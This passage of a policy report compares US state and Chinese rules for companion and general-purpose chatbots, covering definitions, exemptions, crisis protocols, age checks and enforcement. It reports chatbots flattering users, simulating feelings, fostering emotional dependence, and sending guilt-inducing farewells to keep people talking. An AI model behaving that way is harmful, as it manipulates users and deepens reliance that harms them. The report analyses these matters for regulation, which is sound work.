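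That last exemption has the same problem as rules based on intended purpose. A bank or a fitness company could add a chat feature built on a general model, design it to answer questions about the product, and stay exempt even when customers confide in it. The committee excluded features of social media platforms from the exemption, so Snapchat's My AI couldn't rely on it if Snapchat counts as such a platform.

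Because of the business exemptions, a law could also cover the consumer version of an assistant but not the workplace version, and many companies sell both. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, count free, subscription and paywalled services as accessible to the public, but not systems that a company restricts to its own workforce. If the adult in the running example talked to System A at midnight through her employer's account, she might get none of the act's protections, although the model and the conversation would be the same.

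### Laws on AI therapy

A separate group of laws regulates therapy, and these again apply mainly based on what the AI is used for. Gluck and Fryc describe Illinois's HB 1806, adopted in 2025, as covering any AI system used to provide therapy services that require a licensed professional. The law doesn't define chatbots. Nevada passed a broadly similar law that year. Colorado followed in 2026 with *House Bill 26-1195*, which restricts how licensed practitioners use AI in psychotherapy and includes rules on client consent.

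These laws fit a company that offers an AI therapist, or a psychotherapist who lets software run part of a session. They fit System A poorly because its provider doesn't offer therapy, and someone who tells it about her divorce has not obviously received a service that requires a licence. A state could argue that the conversations amount to therapy, but it would then have to explain how they differ from the comfort a friend gives without a licence. The same difficulty arises under EU medical-device law in separating depression apps from wellness apps.

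Some bills try to avoid this problem by considering what users could reasonably believe. Gluck and Fryc place proposals from Pennsylvania and Louisiana in a group that covers a system only if it simulates a conversation with a therapist and creates a reasonable belief that the user is receiving mental health treatment. This definition would fit the Character.AI "therapist" that BEUC tested, which was inconsistent about whether it was a real professional. It would still miss most emotional reliance on general assistants, because people can rely heavily on a chatbot for comfort without thinking that it is treating them.

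### Is a general assistant with memory a companion?

Eichen and Leong explain that the states regulate the operator, who offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of whose model it uses. System B's app can therefore fall under these laws even though its provider built it on someone else's model.

California's law probably covers System A because the system can simulate social interaction, and that test doesn't depend on how it is marketed. Memory strengthens the case, at least under wording like Washington's, because a chatbot that forgets each conversation can hardly sustain a relationship. The provider's best defence would be to claim an exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum lists research assistants and workplace productivity tools among the exemptions found in bills similar to SB 243, and notes that it is often unclear how these exemptions apply to a chatbot with several uses. But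 if some use for work were enough, a companion app could become exempt by adding a feature for drafting emails. A court would therefore have good reason to limit the exemption to tools that serve only exempt purposes.

New York's 2025 law is harder to apply. System A clearly retains information, and with some users it sustains a dialogue on personal matters, but it is unclear whether its emotional questions count as unprompted. If the woman asks for help with a spreadsheet and the assistant replies, "Before we start, how are you feeling about the divorce?", that seems to qualify. If she has just written three paragraphs about the divorce and it asks how she is coping, the provider can say that she prompted the question. An assistant may ask unprompted emotional questions of a few users and never of most, and it isn't obvious how often this must happen before the whole system counts as a companion.

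System A's provider could also invoke New York's exemption for efficiency and research tools. It would have a better argument there than in California if its marketing focused on work, though the slogan "for everything" would make it harder to present the system as an efficiency tool.

A provider could avoid coverage under New York's definition by training its assistant not to raise feelings unprompted. This would change how the product behaves, and users might be a little less drawn into personal conversation. But a user who brings up her feelings herself every night would notice no difference, because the assistant would still remember what she said and answer kindly.

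The answer is clearest under Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which appears to cover the public version of System A. Anyone can access that version, and people use it by conversing with it. The provider might argue from the word "primarily" that the assistant's main job is producing work, with conversation as the means. That reading is unattractive because it would exclude most of the best-known chatbots from a law about chatbots. None of the exemptions in the House text fits a consumer assistant offered for every subject.

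| Law or bill | System A, the general assistant | System B, the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Probably covered | Covered |
| New York, 2025 law | Covered only if it asks emotional questions unprompted and is not an efficiency tool | Covered if, like most companions, it remembers users and asks about their feelings |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Covered in its public version | Covered |
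| GUARD Act, companion rules (proposed) | Probably not covered | Covered |

The GUARD Act would create the largest difference between the two systems for the 15-year-old. It would bar the teenager from System B but probably not from System A, even if both systems had been having the same conversation with the teenager. Some teenagers would presumably switch from System B to System A. The bill's general chatbot rules, including a ban on sexually explicit conduct with minors, would still apply to System A, but its restriction on companionship would not.

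The word "designed" might make the GUARD Act cover more chatbots than its critics expect. The Joint Commission reports that developers of general assistants now train their models' personalities deliberately. Anthropic says it trains Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, but does not want them to see more in the relationship than there is. A prosecutor could cite such a statement as evidence that the company designed its assistant to simulate an emotional relationship. The company would reply that warmth is a way of speaking, and that a good receptionist is warm too. Without a clearer statute, a judge would have to decide how warm an assistant must be to count as a companion.

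### Virginia's case for covering every chatbot

The Joint Commission on Technology and Science, whose staff advise Virginia's legislature, finds that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is "not meaningful" for policy. It says the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that the products share. The study followed the failure of two chatbot bills in the 2026 session, the commission's chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, tells Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*.

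Usage figures support the commission's position. It cites a 2025 British survey in which 78% of teenagers who use AI companions named ChatGPT as their preferred one. The Pew Research Center found that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the teenagers it was meant to protect. The commission also notes that deaths have followed conversations with both kinds of product, although that alone doesn't establish that the conversations caused them.

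Some of the commission's own evidence supports the opposite view. It describes a 2025 study in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis, with problems such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault, and tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the companions. They also recognised the need for professional help in 90% of cases, compared with 40% for the companions. The label is evidently some guide to how safe a product is likely to be. That could justify stricter duties for companions, but it is a poor reason to exempt general assistants entirely, since far more people use them.

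Virginia's two failed bills show how much definitions affect coverage. The House bill, HB 635, resembled New York's law, except that the unprompted questions didn't have to concern emotions. It would have covered System A more easily, because an assistant that asks "Did you finish that report?" might qualify. The Senate bill, SB 796, defined chatbots broadly enough to include general assistants and would have made operators identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent. But it would have applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, so System B, with 300,000, would have been exempt even though this duty seems aimed at systems like it.

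#### The cost of a broad definition

The main objection to covering every chatbot is that it burdens harmless tools. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that definitions based on conversational ability can include tutoring programs and wellness apps whose main function isn't companionship. The widest bills, proposed in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts, cover any automated system that simulates conversation. People are unlikely to become emotionally dependent on an old customer-service menu that follows a fixed script, but Gluck and Fryc note that these bills may cover such menus.

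How much this matters depends on the duties. Adding a line of text to tell users that a tutor is software costs almost nothing, but a protocol for suicidal users and an annual report to the attorney general cost more, particularly for a small company whose app teaches Spanish. The House version of Colorado's bill also set a penalty of $5,000 for each unlawful output, so a fault repeated across a few hundred conversations could ruin such a company. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of the cost of complying with its draft rules. The complaint is fair, even though the Chamber of Commerce has an interest in lighter rules, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether the burden on small tools is trivial or serious.

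Covering the Spanish tutor also has some merit. Its users practise by talking about their day, and a lonely learner may come to look forward to that more than to the grammar. If the tutor runs on a general model, it can probably discuss suicide fluently too. A basic crisis protocol would then be useful whatever the app is for, but a full set of rules about simulated relationships would be excessive.

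The Joint Commission suggests keeping the definition broad and changing how products earn an exemption. A provider could show through a risk assessment that its safeguards work. Or it could limit the product's design, such as by preventing users from chatting for more than three hours continuously or from returning to a conversation that the chatbot remembers. Most customer-service bots could easily accept such design limits, but System A couldn't because of its memory.

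This would remove much of the incentive to relabel products, since a new slogan would not change what a chatbot remembers. But there is little evidence for the particular limits. In the British and Google DeepMind trials, memory had little effect on attachment, and a person can form a strong habit in twenty minutes a day, well short of three hours. Exempting chatbots without memory might exempt some products that people come to rely on. Risk assessments would be more informative, but someone has to judge them, and the Joint Commission acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to do so.

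## What do US state laws require of the conversation itself?

State companion chatbot laws impose some duties on operators when a chat starts and others after time passes, when a user writes about suicide, or when the operator knows the user is 15. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve such laws passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

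| What switches the duty on | What the operator must do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a chat | Tell the user that the chatbot is AI | All twelve states, with conditions in some |
| Elapsed time | Repeat the notice | Every three hours in New York; hourly for minors and three-hourly for adults in Connecticut |
| Words that signal suicide or self-harm | Follow a crisis protocol and refer the user to help | All twelve states |
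| Knowledge that the user is a minor | Block sexual content, limit manipulative features, offer parental controls | Ten of the twelve, and New York from January 2027 |

The notice requirements vary by state. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires notices only if a reasonable user would believe the companion is human, so a chatbot that is obviously software needs no reminders there, however long the conversation lasts. The act also doesn't define "continuous" interaction, so a short break may reset the time counted toward a reminder. Colorado's draft rules would count exchanges as continuous despite temporary pauses, even if the user switches to a new thread or another chatbot persona. It is doubtful whether reminders reduce reliance at all.

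Crisis protocols require more of operators, and they protect adults as well as minors. In Connecticut, an operator must use evidence-based methods to detect messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and then refer the user to resources such as the 988 crisis line. If the user sends another such message, the next referral must follow clinical best practice. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to escalate their response when the signs are repeated or severe.

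These protocols address danger rather than dependence. If the adult on System A writes that it is the only one who still listens to her, none of them requires a response, because she has given no sign of suicide.

### New York's list of forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second chatbot law on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), regulates "covered AI companions", but its definition of the term doesn't mention companionship. It covers any generative AI system that people address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which plainly includes System A. The exemptions for customer service and for efficiency or research tools apply only if the chatbot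 can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant doesn't qualify for them, though it might under New York's 2025 law.

The bill's breadth seems deliberate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, a sponsor, defended the bill by citing Adam Raine, whose family blames ChatGPT for his death, and that the state Assembly passed it unanimously.

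The law lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. Some concern sexual material, drugs or self-harm. The ones most relevant to emotional reliance prohibit a chatbot from:

- suggesting that it is alive or experiences human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting its output as personal opinion or as an emotional appeal
- flattering the user
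- asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- using personal or health information that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago
- encouraging the user to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid professional help

The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship by regulation.

As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have prohibited chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption that a chatbot that had encouraged the harm had contributed to it. Legislators removed these provisions but widened the ban on flattery, which had originally covered only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety.

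Of these prohibitions, the ban on simulated feelings has the strongest evidence, because Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models increased attachment, although their participants were adults. The rule on memory has weaker support, since the two trials that varied memory found little effect on attachment.

The memory rule may also interfere with crisis care. Suppose the 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and returns on Tuesday sounding flat. A careful system would connect the two conversations, but the statute prohibits using mental-health information from a previous session and makes no exception for safety. An operator could argue that background monitoring isn't a feature of the companion, and the law leaves intact the 2025 duty to have a crisis protocol. It would help if the attorney general settled the question by regulation before January.

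Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A pupil might ask which of two opening sentences is better, and the assistant might answer, "I prefer the second." Read literally, the law prohibits that answer as a personal opinion, even though the pupil asked for it.

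#### Everyone is a minor until checked

The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. It also requires the operator to use an approved method to determine that a user isn't a minor before providing any of the listed features to anyone. Without this requirement, the definition would give operators a reason not to ask users' ages. A user's own statement about their age counts only if they say they are under 18.

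In practice, a New Yorker who hasn't passed an age check should get the restricted version. That includes the adult on System A if she declines the check, so a law about children could give her a less warm assistant that doesn't bring up what she confided last week. If she passes the check, the law no longer protects her.

### Connecticut's industry standard

Several summaries describe Connecticut's law as stricter than it is. In May, DLA Piper (2026) quoted wording that barred anyone from offering a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues, who work for the same firm, still described the law this way in September. That test would have nearly banned companions for minors, because almost any large language model can say something harmful if a user pushes it hard enough.

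The enacted law, Public Act 26-15, contains no such test. An operator may not offer a companion to anyone it knows, or has reason to believe, is under 18 unless it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed interactions. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, discouraging the user from seeking help, and any romantic or sexual interaction. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* dates the enactment to 27 May 2026, and the companion provisions apply from 1 January 2027.

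The change shifts the question from what a chatbot could do to what its operator did to prevent it, and an operator can actually comply with that. The weakness is that the industry helps set the standard, so if most companies test little, a company that also tests little may meet it. Tobey and colleagues mention voluntary standards that groups such as Common Sense Media and the Partnership on AI are developing. A court might use those instead, but the act doesn't refer to them.

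The most detailed item on Connecticut's list concerns manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction". The act names eight, including excessive praise, reminding a minor to come back for emotional support, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave. That last technique almost exactly matches the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The provision fits System A much less well because, as with the EU's ban on manipulation, the provider can say that nobody intended the system's warmth to keep anyone talking. Intent therefore matters here too, but it is the intent behind a technique rather than the purpose of the whole product.

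The list also covers output designed to foster "inappropriate emotional dependence". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the act doesn't fully define this term. Someone will therefore have to decide when a teenager's dependence is inappropriate.

### Colorado's reasonable measures

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent responses to minors that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Read literally, this awkward phrase covers a chatbot that pretends to depend on a child, but it less clearly covers a child who comes to depend on the chatbot.

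The rules that the Colorado Department of Law proposed on 11 August 2026 make the phrase more specific. To judge whether measures were reasonable, the department would consider whether the operator had regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests should cover replies that encourage a minor to withdraw from parents, suggest keeping the conversations secret, use guilt or loneliness to prolong a chat, or imply that only the chatbot can understand the minor. The department would also consider whether the safeguards still worked after each update, whether the operator monitored real conversations, and how quickly it fixed the weaknesses it found.

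Colorado's test is close to the test of relationship simulation described earlier for capability thresholds. It applies to the finished product, so System B's provider couldn't refer the state to the developer of its open-weight model. An operator that tested, monitored and repaired its system could defend itself in Colorado after one bad reply, whereas under New York's law, providing the feature is itself the violation.

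The August draft would also turn off memory across sessions by default for minors, though operators could keep data for the minimum period needed to safeguard a child. New York's text lacks this exception. The act prohibits giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, and the draft counts login streaks, badges and extra features earned through time on the platform as rewards.

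Operators would have to explain in their annual report to the attorney general how their protections for minors account for risks that accumulate over time. Few other passages in these laws deal with more than a single reply. The August draft makes the first report, covering all of 2027, due on 1 July 2027, presumably by mistake.

The draft act gives adults less protection. To decide which chatbots are exempt, it lists signs that a service encourages emotionally dependent interaction by design, such as "reinforcement loops that encourage users to return for reassurance". A service with such loops may lose an exemption, but its operator has no duty to remove them for adults. The act does prohibit operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, whatever the user's age. This would help someone like "Maya", BEUC's invented user, whose Character.AI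 "therapist" was inconsistent about whether it was real.

#### Where the rules stand

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, so details of the August text may have changed. According to Crenshaw, the department said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months' notice instead, because that statement doesn't bind later decisions. The final rules still seemed to be pending in early December 2026, less than a month before the act takes effect.

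In *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, Wilson (2026) reports that parents, by contrast, consider phrases such as "reasonable measures" too weak because they leave too much to the companies. The testing factors address part of this complaint, if they remain in the final rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other advocacy groups in asking for stronger rules.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to an independent audit. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, operators also need age assurance, a published child safety policy, and default settings that only a parent can change.

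### Who can enforce the laws

State attorneys general do most of the enforcement. New York's 2025 law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day for a violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Under the new law for minors, the maximum is $25,000 per violation, but the law has no rule for counting violations. If each flattering reply counts as a violation, sending a teenager a hundred of them in an evening could in theory expose the operator to $2.5 million in penalties. The state can also seek damages and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

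Connecticut treats violations as unfair or deceptive trade practices and lets only the attorney general enforce the rules. Colorado's rules are likewise part of its consumer protection law. California's SB 243, by contrast, lets an injured user sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Private lawsuits matter because an attorney general has a limited staff and may not notice a harm that affects one household. They could also expose small operators to many claims over the same fault. New York's legislators evidently preferred to let a public official choose which cases to bring. A family there can still sue under ordinary liability law, as the Raines did in California, but without the presumption of causation in the January bill.

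The largest state action so far relies on older consumer protection statutes. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, ABC News reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. The case shows that states can pursue the provider of a general assistant without first proving that it is a companion. But they can do so only after the alleged harm, and a general ban on deception gives a provider little guidance on how its chatbot should respond in a conversation.

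### Free speech, privacy and fifty different rulebooks

The First Amendment limits a state's power to dictate what people and companies say, and courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. New York's law is open to challenge on this ground because it allows an assistant to tell a minor that a novel is widely admired but not that the assistant loves it. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, asked Colorado for objective safety criteria and age estimation that respects free expression. Mondaq's *Bipartisan Support for AI Regulation in Connecticut* warned that some language in Connecticut's bill might invite First Amendment challenges.

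States can answer that they are regulating the design of a product for children. They have some support from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case then settled, so no appeal court has reviewed her view. Some of the duties are probably easier to defend than others. Courts generally tolerate requirements to make short factual statements, such as a notice that a chatbot is software. A ban on opinions is much harder to defend. Colorado's duty to test safeguards is somewhere in between, since it leaves the operator free to choose the words.

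Age checks raise a privacy problem because an operator has to check everyone to find the minors. Colorado's August draft would have operators reassess a user's age using clues such as payment methods, behaviour and the conversations themselves, so software may search an adult's messages about her divorce for signs that she is a child. Under the draft, operators could collect only the data they need for the check, should delete it soon afterwards, and would have to offer an alternative to official identity documents. The draft also mentions cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether a user is a minor. New York also requires a choice of methods and immediate deletion.

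The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo from New York's main business lobby on an earlier version of the bill, predicted that the law would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The law could have that effect if companies find it easier to exclude teenagers than to build a version without the listed features. But it doesn't prohibit companies from serving minors, and a homework assistant can explain fractions without flattering students or expressing feelings of its own.

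Differing state laws are a burden, particularly for a company the size of System B's provider. Connecticut counts its first notice from any 24-hour period, while Colorado's draft counts it from each calendar day. Connecticut's standard is whether an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, while Colorado calls for an active estimate of age.

An operator can often handle differences between state laws by applying the strictest rule everywhere, and Colorado's draft would accept a report written for another state if the operator adds whatever is missing. Calls for uniform rules deserve some caution, because *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

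The federal government could override the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a proposal for a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress has done little to regulate AI. Under the order, the proposal should leave state child-safety laws in place. If Congress followed that outline, the 15-year-old's protections would probably survive. The reminders and crisis protocols for adults would be more vulnerable, because a state would have to argue that they are also child-safety laws.

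### What each person would receive

The table assumes that each law covers the chatbot, that the operator knows the user's age, and that Colorado adopts its August draft unchanged.

| State, from January 2027 | The adult | The 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York | A notice at the start and every three hours; a crisis referral | The same, plus a ban on simulated feelings, flattery and reuse of confidences |
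| Connecticut | Notices only if the chatbot could pass for human; a crisis referral | Hourly notices on the same condition; a crisis referral; measures against romance and manipulative techniques; screen-time tools |
| Colorado | A notice each day and every three hours; a crisis referral | A more prominent notice; a crisis referral; measures against simulated dependence; no unpredictable rewards; memory off by default |

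The assumption about coverage matters most for the adult using System A in New York, because the 2025 law that requires the reminders may not cover a general assistant, and the broader 2026 law protects only minors. On System B, she would almost certainly get the reminders. If she talked for three hours a night, she would see one at the start and perhaps another at the end.

The 15-year-old is better protected on both systems, provided that the operator finds out their age. Someone who enters a false date of birth would still have to pass another check in New York and Colorado. In Connecticut, the operator might have to infer the user's age from the conversation, for example from repeated mentions of a maths teacher. Even then, the restrictions apply to what the chatbot says and remembers. The teenager could still spend three hours every night talking to a polite chatbot that remembers little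 and claims no feelings, and Connecticut's screen-time tools would help only if the teenager or a parent used them.

None of the three states requires the operator to notice that an adult user's conversations have become longer or that she has stopped mentioning her friends. This is defensible, because adults may choose their own company and a duty to look for dependence would mean monitoring intimate conversations. But it leaves her with only a notice that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows, and a crisis line number if she becomes suicidal.

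## How does China regulate sustained emotional interaction?

In China, unlike in New York, Connecticut or Colorado, a provider must react when an adult seems to depend too heavily on its chatbot. This duty comes from the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic (human-like) AI interaction services ("the Measures"). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) describes them as applying to services that provide "sustained emotional interaction". This criterion depends on how a service converses, so it could cover a general assistant that people confide in.

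### One type of service at a time

China had no general AI statute when the CAC published its draft of the Measures in December 2025 (Jia and Long, 2026, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*). Regulators have instead dealt with one type of service at a time, starting in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps and online shops. Providers must let users switch off personalisation, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

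Rules on synthetic media, such as cloned voices and virtual people, followed in January 2023. These rules, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), cover any internet information service in China that uses the technology. The generative AI rules of August 2023 are broader. According to an official explainer, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, which includes general assistants.

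Providers covered by the Measures must still meet the 2023 duties on training data, content moderation and complaints, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A general assistant has those duties whether or not the Measures apply to it, but the duties do little to address reliance. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, found only a vague call to combat AI addiction in the 2023 rules, with no follow-up enforcement. The Measures draw on China's stricter limits on children's gaming and internet use.

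One product can come under several sets of rules. In April 2026, the CAC also published draft rules on digital humans, which are AI characters with a recognisable appearance. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, therefore advises companies to start from what a product does rather than check one regulation at a time.

### From the draft to the final text

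The draft by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 2025) covered any public AI service that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan noted that this could include nearly every chatbot, since most can respond emotionally when a user prompts them to. They doubted that the CAC would apply the rules that broadly, because doing so would burden Chinese companies competing with foreign ones.

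The final Measures are narrower than the draft. They require the emotional interaction to be continuous, and they exclude several kinds of service that don't involve it. The table compares the draft, as described in Xin's Fudan University study *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), with the final articles, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
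|---|---|---|
| Interaction covered | Emotional | Continuous and emotional |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and research, if they involve no continuous emotional interaction |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time |
| A user who announces suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
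| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other covered services need consent for children under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Safety warnings and guidance; no such ban |
| Training on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Thresholds for a security assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Unchanged |
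| Fines | No amounts given | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Most of the changes make compliance easier. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC might soften the consent rule, because almost all the companies affected train their models on users' conversations. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. That is a good reason to drop the human takeover requirement, although the final text still lets providers use human staff.

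The final text is stricter than the draft for minors, because it removes a parent's option to consent to a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend for their child. It is more permissive for older people, allowing an elderly man, for example, to ask an app to imitate his late wife, which the draft would have prohibited.

### Do the Measures cover a general assistant?

The Measures exclude work assistants only if they involve no continuous emotional interaction, so calling a product a work assistant isn't enough to exempt it. The pet shop's support bot would probably stay exempt in Colorado, but the Measures might cover it in China if it consoles a customer every evening.

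The Measures don't specify how long an interaction must last to be continuous. Duan and colleagues consider continuity the deciding element, so for them a single exchange with customer service is outside the rules and long-term companionship is inside. The woman who tells System A about her divorce every night seems closer to long-term companionship. But most of System A's users never have such conversations, and its provider can argue that it offers a general assistant, not an emotional service.

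The rule on security assessments weakens that argument. A provider must carry out an assessment when it adds functions for human-like interaction, so the drafters evidently expected the rules to cover features within larger products. But a feature for building a virtual girlfriend is easier to identify than a product's general tendency to answer kindly.

The provider must first decide whether its service needs an assessment. The CAC's provincial offices review the reports and can order a provider to carry out an assessment it has failed to do. App stores must also check that apps offering these services have completed their assessments and filings.

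A technical standard may eventually make these decisions more predictable. By February 2026, TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the Measures. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, under which a dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, what it recognises affects its replies, and the replies follow a structured empathetic style.

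Hong's test would classify conversations rather than products. That suits a general assistant, since the rules could cover emotional support but not help with a spreadsheet. The test is harder to apply to a language model that has no separate emotion detector. If the woman writes that she can't stop crying and System A answers gently, it has arguably recognised an emotion and adjusted its reply, which already meets two of the criteria. Almost any considerate answer to an upset person would do the same. The proposal also predates the continuity requirement, so a regulator would still have to decide how many such conversations satisfy it.

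The standard still seemed to be missing when the Measures took effect. In late July, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quoted an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute who listed supporting standards among the work still to do.

### What providers must do

The central ban, in Article 8, concerns excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. English versions connect these parts differently. Economic Information Daily puts "or" before the damage to relationships, which would make each part a violation by itself. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) uses "and", and City-Yuwa's translation also reads more naturally that way. Under that version, an authority would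 have to show that excessive catering led to dependence and that the user's relationships suffered, which is much harder to prove.

Either way, the ban protects adults as well as children and, unlike the EU's rule, doesn't require a manipulative technique or significant harm. Article 10 separately prohibits providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. A company can easily deny such a goal, so the ban in Article 8 is likely to matter more for warmth that nobody designed to keep people talking.

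After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time, either in the conversation or in a pop-up. The full text puts this reminder in a separate sentence that applies to anyone using a covered service, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone both describe it as a measure for users who seem dependent. Applying it to everyone makes the rule much easier to follow, because a provider only needs to track how long each person has been using the service.

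If the provider sees signs of overdependence or addiction, it must show a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. This is a mild response, like the reminders New York requires. The provider must also be able to warn users about overdependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. The Measures don't specify what that guidance should contain or define the signs of overdependence or addiction, and software may not detect those signs reliably.

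The rules for distress are more demanding. When a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user faces a major financial loss or clearly signals a threat to their life, such as suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to ask users for this contact at registration. But if the woman named her husband before the divorce and never changed the entry, the provider might call the man she is trying to get away from.

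When a user asks to stop, by button, voice or keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not keep the person talking. This rule covers the guilt-inducing messages that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps sending when users say goodbye. It is also one of the easier duties to enforce, since an inspector can test compliance by saying goodbye to a chatbot and checking its response.

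Minors get a separate mode with reality reminders and time limits. Their guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Providers must take steps to identify minors and switch them to this mode, and must offer a way to complain about mistakes. For elderly users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help.

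### Tiered supervision and user numbers

Like the 2023 generative AI rules, the Measures provide for "classified and graded" supervision, meaning that the rules should vary with a service's type and risk. The Measures contain no list of risk tiers like the EU's, but their duties vary with the user's age, the severity of a crisis and the size of the service. Article 9 also requires staff and technical safeguards to suit the service's type, scale and users.

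The final rules keep the draft's user thresholds, which require a provider to submit a security assessment to its provincial CAC office once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers must also submit one when they launch a service, so the thresholds matter mostly for services that started small and grew. Major technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest also require an assessment.

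The monthly figure is 1/450 of the EU Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, so it covers many companion apps that fall outside the EU's strictest tier. The EU counts users to decide whether a service belongs in that tier, while China counts them only after deciding that the service offers continuous emotional interaction. If System A doesn't offer such interaction, its millions of users make no difference under the Measures.

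In the assessment, providers must report how long people use the service, users' ages, and how well the provider identifies and handles users in extreme distress. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that has failed to carry out an assessment. But the Measures don't require the provider or the CAC to publish the reports, so outside researchers may learn little about how many users are in extreme distress.

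### Objections from Chinese scholars

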